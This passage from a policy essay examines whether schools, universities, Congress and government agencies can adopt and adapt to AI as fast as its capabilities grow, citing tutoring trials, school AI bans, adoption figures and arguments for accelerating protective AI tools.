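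In the review, some gains were still present after three days to a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI produces long-term gains. Other summaries of the research are more favourable. But Sawchuk (2026) reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that, according to a new review, recently published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are fatally flawed.

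### Whether learning speeds up as AI improves

As with lawmaking, speeding up learning once would not be enough to keep pace with AI. People would have to learn faster and faster as models improve.

The little evidence on this is discouraging. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 reasons much better. It suggests that the coursework rarely needed more than the older model could do. However, both models are now old, the comparison was between different studies, and Sawchuk's caution about pooled results applies here.

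Better models might instead help by persuading more students to practise. Researchers speak of a "five-percent problem", because only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a partial exception, a maths website called Goblins that 6,000 students in Arizona could use in the 2025–26 school year. Students could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher in any of several languages. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, though only 6% used the site for at least half an hour a week. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less. Students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so the higher scorers may simply have been more motivated.

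Jing Liu, who led that study, also tested an AI assistant at the University of Maryland. Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. If the university had measured only how many students had access to AI, it would have counted the trial as progress.

### How fast schools and universities change

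Schools can use AI to prepare lessons faster. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised maths. Those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. They did at least as well as those who saw solutions by human tutors. A school could therefore have usable exercises on a new topic almost at once. Walker and colleagues also cite a trial in England in which teachers who used AI spent less time preparing lessons, with no detectable loss in the quality of their plans.

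As with legal drafting, the saving depends on how carefully people check the result. When researchers gave secondary school teachers in Turkey a general AI assistant, the teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Average test scores did not change significantly, but they fell among students whose teachers were already less effective. Those teachers could have gained the most from good materials, but they may also have been the least able to judge what the assistant produced.

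Deciding what to teach, and which tools to allow, takes much longer than writing a lesson. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, has changed direction several times. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, gives the dates:

| Date | New York City's policy |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks |
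| May 2023 | The chancellor, who runs the schools, says he wants to embrace ChatGPT's potential |
| March 2026 | Proposes guidelines that leave most decisions about student use to teachers |
| June 2026 | Delays the guidelines after protests |
| September 2026 | Bans student use up to eighth grade (about age 14) for the school year |

The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. Los Angeles announced on the same day that it would bar all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on school devices for a year. The decision surprised some of the district's officials.

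Both districts can evidently act fast. New York first blocked ChatGPT about five weeks after its release. Finding a policy that parents and teachers would accept took time, and faster drafting would not have helped. The chancellor admitted in June that the draft had "missed the mark", but its opponents objected to what it allowed, not to the quality of its writing.

A pause can be a sensible way to adapt, given the mixed trial results, but its value depends on what the districts learn in the meantime, and a year is not long. Liu's trial at Maryland ran in autumn 2025, and the results came out in October 2026. If a school district began a similar trial in autumn 2026 and took as long, it would not have results until October 2027, after the pause was due to end. At METR's latest rate, AI capability would have doubled more than three times during the year. The districts may also struggle to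 enforce their limits. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) concludes that turning off generative AI for a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible.

Universities can be just as slow. In *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, McIntosh illustrates this with a working group that spends 14 months on a policy for assessing students, though the figure is not a measured average. At METR's latest rate, AI capability doubles nearly four times in that period. An assignment that AI can't do in one semester may be easy for it in the next.

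McIntosh would have universities appoint someone to tell committees about new AI tools and how staff are using them. Each committee would choose in advance which developments it must hear about. This would keep a policy from being out of date on the day it takes effect, even if it still took 14 months. He doesn't think universities should try to decide faster, because committees need time to deliberate and people accept their decisions partly because they take that time.

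A committee can spend far less time deliberating than its timetable suggests. One that needs seven two-hour meetings and holds one every two months deliberates for 14 hours in about 14 months. If AI helped staff prepare the papers for each meeting within two weeks, the committee could hold all seven in just over three months without giving up any discussion. Members would need some time between meetings to consult colleagues and think, but probably not two months.

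### Why shorter lessons may barely matter

In a hypothetical example, a country wants all 15-year-olds to take a course on checking information from AI. Officials spend four months writing the curriculum and 14 months getting it approved. Training the teachers takes another 12 months, and the course lasts six. The table shows how much sooner the first pupils would finish if AI shortened some of these steps.

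| Step | Without AI | Lesson time halved | Writing time also halved | Teacher training also cut to 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the curriculum | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Approval | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Training teachers | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Teaching the course | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
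| **Total** | **36 months** | **33 months** | **31 months** | **22 months** |
| AI capability doublings (one every 3.6 months) | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

A tutor that doubles the speed of learning makes the whole process about 1.09 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant learning would make it only 1.2 times as fast. The actual time saved could be smaller than this, because schools usually start new courses at the beginning of the school year. If faster writing makes a course ready in July instead of September, pupils will still start it in September.

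Shortening teacher training makes the biggest difference here, and the Nigerian trial suggests this may be possible. Its teachers took one three-day course, because Copilot did the tutoring and they only had to guide students and keep them on task. They also had lesson plans with ready-made prompts, which someone had to write beforehand. Many schools still don't provide even basic training. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey in which 85% of American teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school.

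### How fast a workforce changes

If only new workers learn a skill, it spreads slowly. Suppose people work for 40 years, so that new workers replace 2.5% of the workforce each year. If every new worker has the skill, half the workforce will have it after 20 years. Shortening their training from two years to one brings that date forward by only a year.

Retraining existing workers is much faster. If employers also retrain a tenth of the workforce each year, half will have the skill after about four years. If AI halves the length of the course, employers can train twice as many people in the same paid hours, and half the workforce will have the skill after just over two years. Faster learning therefore matters far more here than in the school example, as long as lack of training time is holding employers back.

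To find out how much AI shortens retraining, researchers would have to measure how long workers take to become competent and whether they find jobs that use the new skill. Trials in medicine come close to measuring time to competence. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of people practising surgery on simulators, with 268 participants in total. Experts rated the technique of trainees with an AI tutor slightly higher than that of trainees with an expert instructor, although the evidence was weak. The AI tutor also added to the trainees' mental load.

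The comparison is encouraging because expert surgeons are scarce, and a tutor that teaches about as well as one could let many more people train at once. But the studies compared how skilled people became, not how long they took to train. Trainee surgeons also have to operate on real patients under supervision, and simulator practice replaces only part of that experience.

Firms have to reorganise their work before new skills make much difference. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Organisations took about fifteen years to adapt to what computers could do. The commentary predicts that AI will spread faster.

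The commentary also warns that AI could slow down the training of experts. Junior lawyers and programmers learn partly by doing simple tasks, which firms can now give to AI. If firms stop hiring juniors, they may later run short of senior people who can supervise the AI's work. The commentary doesn't measure this effect. The shortage would matter less if AI could also do the experts' jobs, but a firm that stops hiring juniors on that assumption won't know whether it was right until its current experts retire.

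### Learning without waiting for institutions

People can also learn from AI directly, without waiting for a school to approve a course. In the invented example above, a 15-year-old who studied alone with an AI tutor might learn the material in three months, less time than AI capability takes to double. Classmates who waited for the official course would finish 30 months later.

Many people already use AI without much help from institutions. *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools* cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. McIntosh cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 staff at American universities, which found that 94% used AI for work, 56% used AI tools their university had not provided, and nearly half did not know of any university policy on using AI.

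Ordinary chatbots can teach motivated adults well. In one trial in the Stanford review, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, using either AI or traditional resources. Those who used AI knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who had mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had mainly asked for help drafting the essay. But students chose how to use the AI, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

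Learning alone suits some people better than others. In Nigeria, students with higher grades and those from better-off families gained the most, even with a teacher in the room. Matthew Kraft, who studies tutoring, told Education Week (2026) that AI can't ensure high attendance, sustained tutoring or strong relationships, all of which successful tutoring needs. Schools are slow partly because they try to teach everyone. If people learn mainly on their own instead, society may adapt quickly on average but leave many people behind.

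Some people may not need to learn the skill. The Turkish students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better while they had it, and an employee who always has AI at work might reasonably care more about that improvement than about exam results without AI. As AI makes fewer mistakes, this argument will apply to more jobs. But someone still has to notice when the AI is wrong or has misunderstood what a customer wants, and people who need this judgement can't develop it if AI does all their practice for them.

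Learning a skill from AI also doesn't give someone permission to use it. A nurse who learns a new procedure from a chatbot still needs a hospital to certify her before she performs it on patients. An insurance clerk might learn in a month to assess claims with AI, but a manager will still have to sign each one until her firm decides who is responsible for mistakes.

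## Whether institutions adopt the tools in time

The fifth premise is that institutions adopt AI tools about as fast as AI advances. They can fall behind because the newest AI may do well in tests but not yet be good enough for their work. Once it is good enough, they still need time to buy a tool, check that it is secure, train people to use it and come to trust the results.

These delays add up. Suppose a model that could check bills reliably came out in January 2027. If a company took four months to turn it into a product, and a parliament took another 14 months to approve the product and train its staff, the parliament would first benefit in July 2028. At METR's latest rate, AI capability would have doubled five times in the meantime.

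### Whether AI is good enough for policy work

AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of such tasks without anyone marking the attempts by hand. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones, where success is a matter of judgement. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

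A lot of policy work is open-ended. A computer can check whether a briefing gives the correct unemployment rate, but not whether it addresses the right question.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This work resembles policy analysis more than most benchmarks do. Epoch graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

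Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own work would not have solved the problem.

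Some of the mistakes would be serious in government. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set such a tight limit on their output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. An official who made the same mistake with a survey might tell a minister that small firms don't care about a new tax, when the online form had failed to load.

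Still, models are also improving quickly at open-ended work. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, when Fable 5.2 took the lead, though Epoch may have changed some of the tasks. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. It now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work.

The Remote Labor Index shows a similar rise. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. But freelance projects come with a client's brief,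 while policy staff often have to work out what the problem is before they can start.

As with drafting, a score of 82% doesn't mean AI saves 82% of the work, and the failures may be in the hardest parts. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task when AI meets the full standard for it. If so, a tool could go from needing constant correction to needing very little within a few model releases. An institution that waited until then to begin its approval process would be delayed by the full length of that process.

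### The adoption gap in the US government

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in using AI and would probably fall further behind. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that write most regulations.

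Job listings are indirect evidence because they show whom an employer wants to hire, and technology companies that build AI raise the private-sector figure. The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that adoption was speeding up.

Vaintrob expected the gap to grow because its causes are long-standing. Agencies have too few technical staff, outdated computer systems, scattered data and slow purchasing rules. Officials get little reward when a new tool works and may be blamed when it doesn't. A company that adopts AI early can use the profits and experience to adopt the next version faster, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers.

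An agency that always uses year-old AI can face a growing disadvantage even though its delay stays constant. At METR's latest rate, the newest AI can handle tasks about ten times as long as the agency's AI can. If the newest AI can handle ten-hour tasks today and the agency's AI can handle one-hour tasks, in a year they will handle tasks of about 100 hours and ten hours, and the gap will have grown from nine hours to about 90.

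Ann Lewis (2026) argues in *AI in government* that most agencies are already interested enough in AI, and that the main barrier is the way government works, such as requiring several offices to approve the same decision. The federal government keeps many of its employees' retirement files on paper, underground in Pennsylvania. Software that read scanned files instantly would produce what Lewis calls "faster inefficiency", because it would barely speed up retirement processing while staff still had to fetch each file by hand.

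Lewis also points out that budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping any money they save. A manager who halves the cost of a process may lose half the budget for it. Until those rules change, companies will face much stronger competitive pressure than agencies to adopt cheaper methods.

### Congress in 2026

Vaintrob's figures end in early 2025, and the Trump administration has since promoted AI throughout the executive branch. Adoption is better documented in Congress, where staff have taken up AI quickly but official approval has lagged.

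*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 Washington Post story published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the House and Senate have both approved chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 Microsoft Copilot licences in summer 2025, but most offices could not sign up until January 2026, and official training began in February. By August, staff were using about half of the licences, and AI capability had doubled about three times since the purchase.

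Many staff did not wait for Congress to adopt AI tools. A former senior aide told the Post that his office subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude and that people used them however they liked. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* describes Zachary Florman, a communications director who could not code. Florman used his free time and his own Gemini subscription to build a tool that alerts users when House leaders announce upcoming bills and summarises each one. He started during the recess in December 2025, and by April 2026 other offices could use it.

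The official route is much slower. Aubrey Wilson criticises the House in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* for putting every new tool through the same security review, whatever the risk. This helps explain the waits of over a year mentioned earlier. Some applicants never get a formal answer. Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and create a faster route for low-risk requests, including minor updates to approved tools. The Senate may face a similar queue, since its security team was assessing about 40 AI tools in April 2026, according to Roll Call.

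The fifth premise depends most on how institutions handle updates. An institution that subscribes to a service can get each new model without a new purchase, so a single slow approval need not leave it permanently behind. But if every update needs its own year-long review, staff will always use AI that is at least a year old. Similarly, Wilson opposes custom models built under multi-year contracts because they would be outdated before anyone could use them.

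Reviewers do have reason to be cautious. House guidance forbids staff from putting constituents' information into a chatbot or letting AI finalise legislation, but most staff who spoke to the Post did not know the rules. One had loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account. Nobody the Post asked could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking the AI rules.

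A lack of trust can keep an institution from using a tool even after paying for it. The Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to support the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) quotes acting librarian Robert Newlen warning that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress". According to Wilson, Newlen also said that CRS could not tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson argues that no AI can meet that standard today, so the platform would go unused.

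The Congressional Research Service would lose its value to Congress if members stopped trusting its work, but it could apply a strict standard to what it publishes and a looser one to internal tasks. If a tool that sorts incoming requests sends one in fifty to the wrong analyst, that analyst can pass it on.

Individual use also speeds up lawmaking less than one would expect from the number of users. A press secretary told the Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week, but that doesn't make any bill pass sooner.

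### Businesses are slow too

Most businesses are not keeping up with AI either. According to a Goldman Sachs tracker reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), about a quarter of US firms use AI, four years after ChatGPT came out. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. These figures are hard to compare with those for Congress, because a firm may count as a user even if only a few of its employees use AI.

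Slow adoption by businesses could give governments more time. Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. If they are right, governments may only need to keep up with how people use AI, not with the newest models. For example, if most insurers take three years to adopt AI for pricing, a law on its use can come two years after the technology and still be in time.

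This doesn't apply to harms that a few people can cause. A criminal gang can start using a new hacking tool the day it comes out, and the damage doesn't depend on how many ordinary firms use AI. The companies that build AI are also among the fastest to adopt it, so their regulator needs to be much quicker than an insurance regulator.

Clinical trials take years and could hold up new medicines even if AI discovers them quickly. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should not simply accept the delay, as some people do, but should ask whether trials could be made faster while staying safe. The same question applies to a legislature's security reviews.

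### Adopting AI too hastily

Vaintrob gives three reasons for the US government to adopt AI sooner. Agencies could respond better to dangers that arise quickly. Elected institutions could keep their influence as companies and lobbyists gain power from AI, and would have enough expertise to oversee the companies that supply it. Starting early would also make rushed adoption later less likely.

The last reason is that an agency that has barely used AI may come under sudden pressure to automate, perhaps after a public failure or an attack. It would then skip tests and accept whatever terms a supplier offered, when AI was more powerful and a mistake could do more damage. If it had started years earlier with low-risk tasks, its staff would know which systems to trust and how those systems tend to fail.

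Vaintrob also sees dangers in steady adoption. People who control a government's AI systems could use them to influence decisions or access private data. Officials who depend on a few AI companies may find it harder to regulate those companies. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and automate their own armed forces more recklessly. Government spending could also attract more investment into AI, leaving society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems.

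Vaintrob therefore recommends measures that make adoption faster and safer. Agencies could hire more technical staff who can test and install products. They could accept each other's security approvals, so that suppliers don't have to repeat the process for every agency. Safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because officials will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they need them. In case the government still adopts AI too late, Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of outside experts who could join agencies at short notice.

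Nobody has tested whether early practice leads to more careful use in a crisis. Vaintrob acknowledges that it could instead make officials too comfortable with AI and too eager to automate. An agency could limit that risk by recording how often its tools make mistakes, so that its confidence in them depends on their performance.

### When a few months change the outcome

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that people should deliberately speed up the AI tools that would help most with the dangers of AI. Some of these tools, such as forecasting systems and automatic fact-checkers, help people understand what is coming. Others help groups reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. A third kind protects against particular threats, for example by detecting a new virus early enough to contain it.

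Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they think a few months can determine whether protection is ready before the danger arrives. But institutions also have to be using the tool by then.

In an invented example, a ministry starts work in January 2027 on security rules for hospital computers. The rules would take 24 months without AI, but a new tool could cut this to 18. In October 2028, after 21 months, criminals start attacking hospitals with cheap AI agents. The tool could therefore get the rules finished three months before the attacks start instead of three months after. However, the ministry's security review delays the tool by nine months.

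| What happens | Rules take effect after | Compared with the first attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry has the tool from the start | 18 months | 3 months before |
| The ministry never uses the tool | 24 months | 3 months after |
| The ministry waits for the tool before starting | 27 months | 6 months after |
| The ministry starts without the tool, which then speeds up all the remaining work | About 20 months | About 3 weeks before |
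| The ministry starts without the tool, which could have helped only with the first nine months' work | 24 months | 3 months after |

Waiting is the worst choice, because the wait is longer than the six months the tool saves. If the ministry starts by hand, a tool that speeds up every stage by the same proportion cuts the remaining 15 months by a quarter, which is just enough. But a tool for researching and drafting the rules saves nothing, because it arrives after the staff have finished that work.

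With a quicker review, even the drafting tool would have brought the rules into effect before the attacks. The tool saves six months out of nine, so it must do the work three times as fast. If the review took four months, five months of work would remain, and the tool would finish it in less than two. The rules would then take effect after about 20.7 months, roughly ten days before the attacks. It would be better still for the ministry to review the tool in 2026, before needing it.

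### Bringing useful tools forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed up a particular tool without waiting for AI in general to improve:

- **Data.** Developers need examples of good work and of mistakes. The lawyers who draft bills for the US House could keep a record of the errors they correct in AI-written drafts, and developers could use it to train a better drafting tool.
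- **Evaluation.** A good test gives developers a target and lets them train a model automatically. It can also turn part of an open-ended task into a verifiable one.
- **Software around the model.** Developers can give a model extra tools or break its work into steps. The next generation of AI may make this work obsolete, but it could still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical few months.
- **Computing power.** As AI takes over more research, progress on each application will depend more on how much computing power people devote to it. Governments could persuade AI companies to reserve some for protective uses, or pay for it themselves.
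- **Preparation for adoption.** Institutions can write standard templates, document how they work and earn their staff's trust in a tool before it is fully ready.

A test can also push a tool in the wrong direction. If developers graded negotiation software by how often it produced a deal, they might end up with software that talks weaker parties into bad deals. To prevent this, the test would have to check whether each side still thought the deal was fair a year later, and waiting for that result would slow training.

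Preparation is probably the most reliable of these for a legislature, because it doesn't depend on guessing which technology will succeed. A parliament that has put its laws into a consistent digital format can use them with whichever model turns out best. It can also do this work without anyone else's consent. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about speeding up useful tools in general. Delaying a harmful tool, by contrast, may require many developers to agree.

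### Objections to speeding up useful tools

Companies might build the tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that a valuable application will usually appear soon after it becomes possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. But they think the most profitable applications could arrive a few weeks or months sooner, and those with few paying customers perhaps years sooner. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that companies may cut back their own work when someone else funds a tool, which would cancel the gain, but that this adjustment could take a year or two. Even a one-year lead is useful if the danger arrives during that year.

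Some evidence suggests that government is not a priority for the AI industry. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of the fields where they expect the most powerful models to be most valuable. They deliberately left out government, and they argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. However, their benchmark does include legal work, and a model that gets better at contracts will probably get better at legislation too. Virginia also had no trouble finding a start-up to review its regulations.

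The objection is therefore fairly convincing for drafting tools, but much less so for tools that would have very few buyers, such as software that checks whether countries are obeying a treaty. It also concerns only who builds the tools, and companies can't make a parliament approve them any faster.

Another worry is that work on useful tools would speed up AI as a whole, including its dangers. Forethought suggests in its appendices that this depends on the tool. Negotiation software is far from the core of AI research, so it would affect overall progress only slightly, speeding it up by adding to excitement about AI or slowing it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Software that automates safety research is riskier, because the same methods could help automate research on making AI more powerful. Supporters would have to weigh the benefit of having it early against that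 risk.

Training officials and shortening security reviews should do little to speed up AI development overall. If they brought a safety rule forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by a week, they would still be well worth doing.

The most troubling objection is that tools for cooperation also work for people with bad aims. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that small groups could use them to gain power and keep it. Officers planning a coup, for example, have to find allies without revealing the plan to anyone who might report it, and confidential negotiation software could let them do that. Software that makes promises binding could also be used for threats, and people might bind themselves to choices they later regret.

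This is a reason to favour tools that are of little use for secret plots, such as software that finds errors in published bills. Developers of negotiation tools could restrict them to talks whose existence is public, even if the details stay private, though a determined group might build its own version.

Who gets the tools first also matters. Vaintrob warns that if only some parts of government become skilled at using AI, they could gradually take over responsibilities from the rest without anyone intending it. People familiar with the House's operations told the Post that the House had moved quickly partly because members can't oversee the executive branch properly if they don't keep pace with how it works.
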